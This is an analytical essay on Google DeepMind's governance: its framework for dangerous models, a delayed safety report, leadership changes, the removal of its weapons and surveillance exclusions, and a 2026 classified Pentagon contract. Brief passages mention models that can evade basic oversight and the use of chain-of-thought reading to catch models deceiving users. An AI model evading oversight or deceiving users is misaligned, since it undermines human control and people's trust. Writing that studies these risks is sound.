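Pichai and Hassabis each wrote to staff on the day of the merger. Pichai began with how Google had used AI to improve Search, YouTube, Gmail and the Pixel camera. He said the new unit would help Google "build more capable systems more safely and responsibly". Its first big project, under Jeff Dean, would be a series of powerful models, later named Gemini, that could handle more than text.

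Hassabis began his note with the founding of DeepMind and wrote that AI, and eventually AGI, could bring "one of the greatest social, economic and scientific transformations in history". He mentioned products later, alongside research.

The two notes give different but compatible reasons for creating Google DeepMind. Pichai's reason was that Google needed better AI for its products, and Hassabis's was that a bigger lab would reach AGI and its benefits sooner. Both reasons supported the same work as long as the best way to reach AGI was also the best way to build a good chatbot. When the two differed, Pichai had the authority to choose between them.

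They agreed on the need for speed. Hassabis told staff they needed "greater speed, stronger collaboration and execution" and simpler decision-making. Three years later, he said he had wanted to build AGI slowly, with time to understand each step. He may have believed that in 2023 too and thought the race left him no choice, but he didn't express that regret to his staff.

Hassabis also announced a Scientific Board to oversee the unit's research and direction. Kavukcuoglu would lead it and choose its members with Hassabis, Legg, Dean and the Google Brain leader Zoubin Ghahramani. All five worked for Google. This was an ordinary way to run a research department, but the new board had little in common with the 3-3-3 board, which would have included people from outside the company.

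### From research lab to product unit

In 2015, Hassabis mentioned more than 100 research scientists. An undated profile excerpted in Briefly's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI* puts his team at more than 6,000.

Much of that growth came from Google moving its own teams into the unit. In April 2024 Pichai put everyone who built AI models there to, in his words, "deliver capable AI for users, partners and customers" (*Google squashes AI teams together in push for fresh models*, 2024). Google Research, which had trained some of those models, would concentrate on other computer science. That October, the team behind the Gemini app, one of Google's most important products, also joined Google DeepMind. In 2018, by contrast, Google had taken a product team away from DeepMind because the lab supposedly wasn't the place to run a growing product.

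The measures of success changed too. During the independence talks, Hassabis had told staff to look for problems big enough to win a Nobel Prize. In August 2026, Pichai praised the unit's robotics research but gave numbers only for its products, including more than 900 million downloads of Gemma, its family of free models. Delays matter more for products than for scientific problems, because a late product loses customers to competitors and everyone can see that it's late.

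Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but had still not released it in August. Nolan, who spoke to three current employees and one former one, reports that the model missed three deadlines. Three engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding. One of them said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI on chat. The same engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out.

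Four people can't represent the views of thousands, and Google disputed parts of this account. The unit also had a success in late 2025, when Gemini 3 beat its rivals' models and OpenAI declared its own code red. But a lab that can go from first place to "catching up" in about eight months will find it hard to let many of its best people work undisturbed on a problem that takes ten years.

According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), researchers from the two original labs stayed on separate continents after the merger, which complicated decisions and frustrated people on both sides. Over 2026, Google gathered most of the leaders working on Gemini in California.

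Some well-known scientists left. John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis for AlphaFold, went to Anthropic, as did two colleagues from the AlphaFold team. Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, left for OpenAI in the same week in June that Jumper left. David Silver, a distinguished researcher in London, started a company that raised $1.1 billion.

The employees Nolan spoke to mostly attributed these departures to competition, rather than to scientists protesting against a product company. Rivals were offering a great deal of money, some of those rivals were about to go public, and people were tired of being behind. The AlphaFold researchers left for another company that sells chatbots. A few others resigned over Google's military contracts.

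### Limits on publishing

DeepMind had built its reputation on published papers. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing current and former researchers, reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish. Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication, and researchers had to convince several staff members that a paper should be published.

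The transformer shows why Google might want to delay publication. Google researchers published the design in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the product that caused the code red. One researcher told the newspaper they couldn't imagine Google publishing a paper like that today. The six-month wait only delays publication, although results in this field are often out of date by then.

A lab can also have safety reasons to hold back research, since publishing a way to make a model much more capable, or to break its safeguards, might do harm. But the reported rule was about competition. One source said that the lab had blocked a paper that compared Gemini unfavorably with OpenAI's GPT-4. If true, that is much worse than keeping a trade secret, because the public needs to know about a model's weaknesses and its developer is often the first to find them.

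Google DeepMind replied that it was updating its policies while preserving its teams' ability to publish. It still publishes a lot, including on safety. Outsiders can't tell how many papers the policy has delayed or stopped.

### Who checks the mission from inside?

Google DeepMind has a written framework for its most dangerous models and two internal councils that deal with safety. All the council leaders it has named are its own executives.

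Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice president for responsibility, co-chair the Responsibility and Safety Council. Google DeepMind describes the council as "advising and partnering with" the teams whose projects it evaluates. In December, Google DeepMind (2025) added that the council monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments.

The lab doesn't say on its website who appoints the council's members, though senior managers presumably do. Nor does it say that the council can stop a release. A team would probably hesitate to ignore Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, so the council may have more power in practice than the word "advising" suggests. But her superiors, including the head of the lab and Pichai, could overrule her.

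The **AGI Safety Council** deals with extreme risks from more powerful systems. Shane Legg, the only one of the three founders still in the same main job, leads it. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it analyses these risks and recommends safety measures. Whoever runs the lab, or Google, could decline to follow its recommendations. The lab doesn't explain how people join this council either, but a Google DeepMind job advert placed the council's operations manager in the lab's responsible development team.

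The third check is the **Frontier Safety Framework**, a set of rules for deciding when a model has become dangerous and what to do about it. Google first published it in May 2024. The latest edition the lab lists is version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026. Rijo (2026) points out in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that this is the fourth edition in 23 months.

The main thresholds are "critical capability levels". A model reaches one when, without safeguards, it could raise the risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines five, each with a recommended level of security against people stealing the model or tampering with it. The security levels follow a scale by the research organisation RAND, on which a higher number means protection against stronger attackers.

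| Threshold | What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear | Help people with low to medium resources cause additional harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to cause additional severe harm | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a result | 2+ |
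| AI research, acceleration | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | 3 |
| AI research, automation | Fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | 4 |

Version 3.1 also introduced two lower thresholds, called tracked capability levels. One covers weapons that could cause "significant but not severe harm". The other covers models that understand their situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out them seriously undermining human control.

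If Google trains a new model that might help someone make a biological weapon, staff test it for that ability before its first general release. They give it extra tools and computing power so that they don't underestimate what it can do. If the results pass an alert threshold, set slightly below the critical level, they assess how close the model is to that level and draw up a response plan.

If the model reaches the critical level, Google DeepMind adds safeguards, which might include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring accounts or checking who the users are. Its staff then try to get around the safeguards and write a safety case, an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google can release the model only after "the appropriate governance function" has agreed.

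Somebody at Google can stop a release, but the 2026 edition doesn't identify the governance function responsible. Its short section on governance mentions only legal, compliance and safety reviews "with escalation procedures". The February 2025 edition named the two councils and a Google compliance council as examples of bodies that would approve a response plan. Google may have removed the names because it was reorganising, or to leave itself free to choose. An outsider now can't tell whose approval a dangerous model needs, or whether Pichai can give it himself.

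The rules also leave a lot to judgement. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis" and that safeguards should be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation". The security levels are recommendations, and Google can use a lower level if it considers the protection adequate. Google DeepMind recommends level 4 for the automation threshold but stresses that the whole industry has to adopt it.

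Google may also take other companies' models into account. If a competitor already sells a model that is just as good at cyberattacks and has weaker safeguards, Google can treat the additional risk from its own model as low. This is partly reasonable, because an attacker could use the competitor's model anyway. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful company's safeguards become the standard for all of them.

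Still, the framework is much more specific than the word "responsibly". It requires a decision before a release, covers risky uses of models inside Google, and gives critics definite thresholds to ask about. Google can rewrite the framework and has done so three times. But since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required large AI developers to publish such a framework and follow it, though it leaves most of the contents to them.

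### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 critics accused Google of breaking its promise to report publicly on what its new models could do and on the risks. The promise was among the voluntary safety commitments that Google and other companies made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in Seoul in 2024.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. On 16 April, it published a six-page model card, a document about a model's abilities and tests. Experts complained that the card gave few details and didn't mention the Frontier Safety Framework. A fuller version followed on 28 April, almost five weeks after the release.

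Google said that the March version was "experimental" and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But within days, Google had offered the model to everyone who used the Gemini app, including people who didn't pay. The excuse would be decent for a test with a few hundred people, but the promise to report on new models means very little if a company can call a product experimental while millions of people use it.

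The fuller report included important information that had been missing. Google said in it that the model had not reached any critical capability level but had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks, and that a later version might reach the critical level within months. The framework exists to produce such warnings. It seems to have worked inside the company, but people outside found out late.

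In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians, including members of the House of Lords, signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organised the letter. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that the model had gone through rigorous safety checks. No regulator fined Google, and neither council commented in public. The commitments were voluntary, so the only penalty was some bad publicity.

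### Hassabis steps back

On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would become the lab's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, and that Kavukcuoglu, until then chief technology officer, would run the lab as a senior vice president under Pichai. Kavukcuoglu would oversee Gemini, research on new models, and the teams for the app and for outside developers.

The messages to staff repeatedly invoked the mission. Pichai called Hassabis's new work on AGI "vitally important to Alphabet and humanity". Hassabis wrote that people at the lab had to get the next steps right to "ensure this all goes well for humanity", and that Kavukcuoglu had been "championing GDM's mission from day one". This wording is weak evidence that the mission will last, because companies rarely announce that they are abandoning one. The new reporting lines are better evidence of who will decide what Google releases.

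Hassabis presented the change as his own choice, saying it would give him "time and space to focus on the big picture". There is good support for his account. *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking who said that nobody had pushed him out. He had been handing Gemini and the consumer products to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. The Information argued that the news didn't mean much, because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day.

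Hassabis might also do more good this way. Governments are deciding how to regulate AI, and as a Nobel laureate with no release deadlines, he could spend his time on that. He won't spend all of it there, though, because he still runs Isomorphic Labs and told staff he would be doing more for it.

Others saw a loss of control. Some employees told Axios that the lab was losing influence within Google because a senior vice president had replaced a chief executive (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*). Three engineers told Nolan that power was moving to California. A Google spokesperson denied this, pointing out that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London. Constantin (2026) adds in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Hassabis had demanded and won more control after an embarrassing failure of Google's image generator in 2024. He was now giving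 up some of that control.

The title of chair doesn't replace that control. DeepMind had not previously had a chair separate from its executives, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down, but will remain with*, and neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned a board. The unit has no shareholders, so a chair may have no votes to cast. Hassabis can advise Kavukcuoglu against a release, but he no longer manages the people who would have to delay it.

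Both readings are probably right. Hassabis wanted to leave the daily work, and by leaving it he lost the power to decide things before Pichai heard about them. Pichai could always overrule him, so the formal change is smaller than it looks. But it matters more than its formal size suggests, because Hassabis had come to argue that influence inside Google was a better safeguard than a legal structure. If Albergotti's sources are right, Hassabis had been giving up that influence for a year before the public was told who was really in charge of Gemini.

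Kavukcuoglu's own views are less well known. *Building AI that benefits humanity* (Mai, 2024) quotes a podcast on which he compared AI to aeroplanes and bridges, which engineers design to be safe from the start. He also said that AI was spreading very fast, and "Sometimes, maybe it's too fast". He now has to act on these views while Google plans to spend up to $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, largely for AI, according to The Straits Times. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who is deeply involved in Gemini, says he likes to "poke and prod" Kavukcuoglu.

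In late August DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google would move a responsibility team of about 90 people from Google DeepMind to its global affairs organisation, which handles lobbying and public policy. Staff worried that the team would lose independence and find it harder to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* mentions a related fear that the team would lose access.

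A safety team outside the lab could be more independent, because its managers wouldn't have a model to ship. But lobbyists want governments to think well of Google, so they too have reason to dislike bad news. The move also fits poorly with Google's reasoning in 2024, when Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that he was moving Responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled".

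The first big release under Kavukcuoglu was more reassuring. On 30 September, Google said that because of safety concerns it would, for now, give only a restricted group access to its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon (Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026)). Google did this even though it had been losing ground to its rivals and had strong commercial reasons to release the model widely. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published on 13 October, set out Google's approach to the model's safety and security.

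Google's own framework also gives it the most freedom in restricted releases. Google can give a model to a few trusted testers without running the full test for dangerous capabilities if the unnamed governance function accepts the risk.

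## What happened to the promise on weapons and surveillance?

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed not to use the lab's technology for military purposes. Turner quotes Hassabis's description of the term in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*: "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use Gemini for classified work. Google has never said publicly when the 2014 term stopped applying, or whether anyone formally cancelled it.

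### Project Maven

The first big fight over military AI at Google began outside DeepMind, with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google supplied some of the technology. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), the military used the analysis to help choose targets.

In April 2018 about 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Pichai to cancel the work. *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence* (Kelleher, 2018) reported that dozens resigned the next month. Google's leaders resisted at first, then said they would not renew the contract. Days later, according to AP, they promised not to use AI for weapons.

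Google also dropped its bid for a $10 billion Pentagon contract that year. *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner's longer essay, quotes a March 2026 New York Times report that some Pentagon officials still hesitated to rely on Google because it had walked away in 2018.

### The 2018 list

Pichai published the AI Principles on 7 June 2018. Google listed seven objectives, such as being socially beneficial and accountable to people, and four kinds of AI that it would not design or deploy. These included weapons, and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google said it would keep working with armed forces in other areas, including cybersecurity, training, recruitment, and search and rescue.

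This policy applied more widely than the 2014 term. It covered all of Google, including Google Brain and the cloud business, neither of which DeepMind's founders controlled. But it allowed a lot of military work that the 2014 term, as Hassabis described it, would have ruled out. Google could, for example, sell army recruiters software that included DeepMind's technology.

The weapons clause also had a large gap, because it covered technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". A missile guidance system clearly fits that description. A language model that summarises intelligence reports has no principal purpose of that kind, even if an officer picks a target after reading the summary. Google had also kept the right to change the list, writing in its *AI Principles* that it "may evolve".

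That year, DeepMind, its three founders and Jeff Dean also signed a separate pledge organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology. They promised not to take part in or support making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human intervention. Over 5,000 people signed the pledge. It is clearer than the AI Principles about what counts as support, but nobody can enforce it.

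### The 2025 rewrite

On 4 February 2025, Hassabis and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, announced new AI Principles in Google's *Responsible AI*. The new principles replaced the seven objectives and four exclusions with three broad tenets: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and "collaborative progress, together". Hassabis and Manyika didn't mention weapons or say that Google had removed anything.

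The table compares the clauses that matter most for military work. The newer wording comes from the announcement of the principles and from a copy of their text captured on 24 September 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policies.

| Subject | 2018 | Since February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | No technology likely to cause overall harm; where there is a material risk, only if the benefits substantially outweigh it | Assess whether the benefits substantially outweigh the potential risks |
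| Weapons | None whose principal purpose or implementation is to injure people, or directly help to | No equivalent clause |
| Surveillance | None that violates internationally accepted norms | No equivalent clause |
| International law and human rights | No technology whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Oversight and due diligence to align with "user goals, social responsibility", and those principles |
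| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| General-purpose tools | One factor in judging a use | Still a factor |

The change to the clause on international law is less obvious than the removal of two other clauses, but still substantial. In 2018 Google ruled out any technology whose purpose broke widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Google now promises oversight that takes account of those principles along with the user's goals. If the user is an army whose goals conflict with human rights, the policy doesn't rank one above the other.

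NYU Stern's *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". That is a little harsh, because Hassabis and Manyika also wrote in the announcement that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, which is a firmer commitment than any in the policy itself.

Hassabis and Manyika gave three reasons for the rewrite. AI had become a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, so rules from 2018 needed updating. Governments and international bodies such as the G7 had published common standards that companies could follow. And countries were competing to lead in AI in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape". The two men thought democracies should lead, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and that companies and governments with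 these values should work together on AI that "protects people, promotes global growth, and supports national security".

The first reason is a good argument for a new weapons clause, since the phrase "principal purpose" fits Gemini badly, but it doesn't explain why Google needed no clause at all. The second has little bearing on weapons, because common standards for AI deal mostly with civilian uses and the European Union's AI Act exempts military systems. Only the appeal to democracies explains why Google would want to remove these particular limits.

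### Did the principles change in substance?

After the rewrite, Hassabis told TIME that "nothing's changed about our principles". He said the fundamental rule had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm, and that respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

He is right that the 2018 list included a test of whether benefits outweighed risks, but the test applied only to the first exclusion, on technologies that risk causing overall harm. The weapons clause had no such exception, so Google would not build the weapons it covered even if it believed the benefits were greater. In 2025 Google extended the test to uses it had previously ruled out.

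Turner objects that weighing benefits against harms is not a principle. He thinks a principle must settle the matter beforehand, so that nobody can argue it away once breaking it looks attractive. Hassabis also said in the same interview that "we've updated things recently" because the world had become more dangerous. That is a serious reason to change a policy, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing has changed.

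A better defence than the one he gave is that the rewrite may have changed less in practice than on paper. Google could probably have sold Gemini to the Pentagon for many purposes under the old rules because of the gap in the weapons clause. Its cloud contract with Israel, Project Nimbus, ran for years while that clause was in force. But the 2018 clause covered how a technology was implemented as well as its purpose, so Google would have struggled to sign a contract that allowed Gemini to select targets without at least a binding limit on that use.

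### What can the Pentagon do with Gemini?

The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with several AI companies in 2025, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. It then pressed them to make their models available on classified networks without their usual restrictions. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", which endangered its business with defence contractors. OpenAI and xAI signed agreements to provide their models on classified networks.

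Google signed at 4pm on Monday 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). A Pentagon official confirmed the agreement, and Google said it had amended an existing contract. Most of what the public knows about the terms comes from one person who spoke to The Information. Reuters' *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports* (2026) lists them:

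- The Pentagon can use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- The two sides agree that the AI is not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons and their choice of targets, and "should not be used for" either unless people have "appropriate" oversight and control.
- Google has no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

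Suppose an officer wants Gemini to profile thousands of Americans using location data the military bought from a broker. Legal experts told Nolan that US law allows the government to buy such data and analyse it with AI. If a filter made Gemini refuse, Google would have to remove the filter, according to Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI. The officer would be ignoring the sentence about mass surveillance, but experts said the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to follow it.

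The stated limits are narrow even if the Pentagon respects them. "Domestic" leaves out everyone outside the United States. The clause also permits autonomous weapons with "appropriate" human oversight, and the reported terms don't define "appropriate".

Bullock thought OpenAI's contract gave a firmer guarantee against some kinds of domestic surveillance. He added that OpenAI had published only part of its contract, and that other clauses might weaken the guarantee. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called Google's agreement "strictly weaker" on the available evidence.

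Google told Reuters that it remained committed to the consensus against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. It described the arrangement as "API access" to its commercial models on standard terms. An API lets a customer's software send requests to a model, normally on the provider's servers, where the provider can check for misuse. Turner thinks the military will run Gemini on isolated servers that send nothing back to Google, a guess that fits how classified networks work.

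If he is right, Google also loses some of its safety measures. One of the best ways to catch a model deceiving its users is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Google's staff couldn't do this on a classified network, and Turner doubts that the military would have people trained to do it.

The full contract is classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*. Outsiders don't know which units use Gemini, what they use it for, or whether anyone independent checks that use. Google may have won protections that haven't leaked, in which case the experts' verdict is too severe. But Google could have described any such protections in general terms without revealing military secrets.

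A Google DeepMind researcher who opposes the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are too large and slow to run inside a drone, so the immediate danger is smaller than talk of killer robots suggests. He worried about the precedent, because Google would find it hard to tighten the terms once much more capable models exist.

### Staff protests since Project Maven

Staff had objected to military work well before this deal. TIME reported that nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of the lab, signed a letter in May 2024 asking it to end military access to its technology and set up a new body to prevent such access in future. They were responding partly to reports about Google's contract with Israel. Months later, they had received no meaningful reply.

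| Date | What staff signed | Signatures | What Google did |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | Petition against Project Maven | About 4,000 | Let the contract end |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind letter against military contracts | Nearly 200 | Kept the contracts |
| Early 2026 | Petition asking Jeff Dean to stop a deal without "red lines" | About 250 | Signed the deal |
| April 2026 | Letter asking Pichai to refuse classified work | Over 600, later about 1,000 | Signed the deal |

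Counts of the last letter's signatures differ because people kept signing. It had more than 560 when staff published it, hours before the deal became public, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. A summary on daily.dev gives over 580, including more than 20 directors and senior researchers from Google DeepMind. The signatories argued that Google could not see or limit what the military did on isolated networks, and would have to rely on the Pentagon's assurances.

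Google was more confident than it had been in 2018. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, defended the contract the day after Google signed it (Miller, 2026, *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest*). Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the US military. One researcher told Nolan that some colleagues hadn't heard of the agreement or the letter.

The 2026 protest failed, although the one against Project Maven had worked in 2018. The Maven petition had about four times as many signatures, even though Google was much smaller then. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs have since weakened tech workers' position. She also said Google had learned from the episode and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organise.

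Turning down the government had also become riskier for Google. In 2018 it could drop one contract and lose some revenue. By April 2026 it had seen what happened to Anthropic and was facing antitrust cases brought by the same government that wanted the deal.

#### The union

In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind's London office asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. According to Fortune (2026), recognition would cover around 1,000 people. Their demands went beyond this contract:

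- Google should restore its commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.
- It should create an independent ethics oversight body.
- Individual employees should be able to refuse work on moral grounds.
- Google should stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI.

The campaign's plans also included "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on core products such as Gemini.

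CWU members at the lab had voted by 98% to seek recognition, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Only union members voted, so the result doesn't show what most of the 1,000 staff wanted. Morningstar's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* quoted a spokesperson for the lab as saying that "there has been no vote to unionise".

Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a conciliation service. Ground News' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* reports that Google declined because it prefers direct dialogue with its roughly 7,000 UK employees. Google and the unions appear not to have reached a recognition agreement by early December 2026.

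If the talks fail, the unions can ask the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body, to order recognition. But British law would then normally require Google to bargain only about pay, hours and holidays, so it could still refuse to discuss the Pentagon. The right to refuse work might be the most durable demand if Google put it in employment contracts, because Google would then need existing staff's consent to withdraw it. A restored weapons clause would again be a policy that Google could rewrite.

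#### The resignations

Turner left on 9 June 2026. When he wrote his essay, he knew of only one other person who had quit over the deal: René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security. Mayrhofer said Google's management had "lost its moral compass". *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reports that he considered the decision to leave "unavoidable". Dean left in August to start his company, but he hasn't said that the Pentagon deal was a reason.

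Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 and worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids more efficiently. In an interview for *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said that learning about Google's contract with Israel had made her question her role. She stopped working the day after the Pentagon deal became public, and used sick leave and holiday to cover the time.

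Liguori addressed the lab's mission in her farewell letter. She wrote that she could imagine a world in which AI helped to cut waste and "benefit humanity", but "it's not this world". Her objection was broader than Turner's, because she no longer believed that the lab's technology would do more good than harm.

The BBC then spoke to several people who had recently resigned from Google DeepMind or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, reported that they considered oversight of the technology inadequate, and that staff feared criticism would damage their careers. If that fear kept some from objecting, the number of resignations and signatures understates the opposition. Still, only a small minority of the lab's thousands of employees has publicly objected, and the contract was still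 in place at the end of October.

### Would refusing have made any difference?

Google can argue that the Pentagon would have got AI from other companies anyway. OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms, and on 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies, including Google, with agreements for classified networks (EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026)). Google called itself part of a "broad consortium" of companies supporting national security (Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026)). Project Maven also supports the argument, because it continued with other contractors after Google left.

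Google's decision still mattered to the Pentagon. After the dispute with Anthropic, a senior official said the military would "never again" rely on one AI provider, and he presented the new agreements as a statement of support from the biggest technology companies. Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have rejected his proposed limits and that xAI would have supplied its models regardless, but he thinks a refusal by Google, on top of Anthropic's, might have encouraged other companies to hold out for better terms.

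That is plausible but speculative. OpenAI had signed two months earlier, and the government had shown that it would punish a company for refusing. Google's refusal would probably have done more to change the terms than to limit the military's access to AI. The argument about rivals is therefore a fair reply to anyone who thinks Google could have kept AI out of war, but it doesn't explain why Google accepted what may be the weakest limits of any company that has revealed its terms.

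Only weeks before, in February 2026, Google had also withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, even though its entry had been successful and other companies were free to build them. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but Bloomberg saw records that mentioned an internal ethics review.

### Does helping democracies benefit humanity?

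Hassabis told TIME that people could no longer assume democratic values would win. If an authoritarian state gained a decisive military lead through AI, people far outside the United States would suffer. AI can also help a military intercept missiles or defend hospitals against cyberattacks. Someone who sincerely wants to benefit humanity could decide to do this work.

One country's military serves only part of humanity, but Google could still benefit humanity by working with such a customer. Unlike most customers, militaries deliberately harm some people as part of their work. Whether humanity gains overall depends on whom they harm and why, and on what would have happened otherwise.

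The reported terms make this very difficult to judge. Google says it goes ahead only when benefits substantially outweigh risks, but it made that judgement once, when it signed, for every lawful purpose the Pentagon might have, and it can't weigh uses it doesn't know about. Turner notes that even Anthropic still doesn't know what part, if any, its model Claude played in the bombing of a girls' school in Iran.

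Those terms also fit badly with the values that Hassabis and Manyika gave as the reason for working with democracies. The leaked parts of the contract don't require the Pentagon to respect human rights beyond what US law demands. The clause about domestic surveillance doesn't protect foreigners abroad whose messages the military analyses with Gemini. The government also largely decides for itself what is lawful. Turner cites its deadly attacks on boats off Venezuela, which the Pentagon calls legal and some independent experts have described as possible war crimes.

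Critics inside the company made a similar compromise at first. Many who signed the petition to Dean opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but the organisers left this out to improve their chances, a decision Turner regrets.

His later proposal shows that Google could have helped a democratic military without accepting every lawful use. It allowed missile defence, logistics, and intelligence work on identified people. It ruled out mass profiling of any nationality and AI that selects and attacks targets without human control over each attack. The Pentagon would almost certainly have rejected it, but it is a counterexample to the claim that a company must either accept the government's terms or abandon democracies to their enemies.

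### "Trust is not governance"

Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, drew a more general lesson in his essay *Trust is not Governance*. He describes the lab's record as a series of safeguards that lapsed: an ethics board effectively abandoned after one informal meeting, a weapons exclusion that Google dropped, and then the Pentagon contract. Hassabis had bet that trust inside Google would protect the lab's values better than formal structures, and Kirsch calls the contract the litmus test of that bet.

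On the public evidence, the bet failed this test. Turner asks what Hassabis's position inside Google achieved, and says the staff who raised ethical concerns won no binding concession. Hassabis may have prevented something worse, but it is hard to think of much worse terms that Google would have needed to accept.

The drone competition is evidence on the other side, but it doesn't clearly favour trust, because an ethics review is a form of governance even when the company runs it. Reviewers could see what the drones were for, and Google withdrew. They have much less information about how a general-purpose model will be used on a classified network, because the military chooses the uses after Google has signed.

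Anthropic is a harder case for Kirsch. Its leaders kept their limits under much greater pressure than Google is known to have faced, and their decision seems to have depended heavily on their own convictions. Kirsch could count the refusal as a success for governance, since Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with an unusual governance structure, but that structure didn't forbid the deal. The refusal is consistent with Turner's conclusion that some people do stand firm, but society can't rely on them to.

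Formal rules also need someone willing to defend them. Google put its 2018 list in writing after staff fought for it, but the list lasted less than seven years.

### From DeepMind's term to Google's policy

DeepMind's founders could demand a ban on military use in 2014 because Google wanted to buy their company. They lost that leverage after the sale. Google set the next important limit in 2018, in response to its own employees. DeepMind's staff benefited from it, but DeepMind had no say over how long it would last.

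For a while the lab's own Operating Principles ruled out weapons and surveillance too, but after the merger the lab referred readers to Google's AI Principles instead. So when Google deleted the exclusions from its principles in 2025, the lab's website had no separate list that still included them.

The merger also made the 2014 term almost impossible to apply. The term covered "technology coming out of DeepMind", which was a clear enough category when DeepMind was a separate lab in London. But Gemini came from a unit that combined DeepMind with Google Brain, whose work the term had never covered. Google couldn't sell its best AI to any military if the term applied to everything the new unit made, but a term limited to the old DeepMind's work would soon cover nothing that the Pentagon wanted.

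The founders might have objected to either reading, but Suleyman had left, and Legg has not publicly challenged the change. Hassabis, who had negotiated the original ban, co-wrote the announcement of the policy that removed the promise that had replaced it. He may have changed his mind about military work for good reasons, but by then he was also an executive of the company whose conduct the ban was supposed to limit.

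The 2026 agreement is a contract, as the 2014 term reportedly was, but the other party is now the Pentagon. Google can rewrite its AI Principles again at any time, but it would need the Pentagon's consent to change its duty to adjust Gemini's safety filters.

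## Could a company owned by Alphabet be legally bound to benefit humanity?

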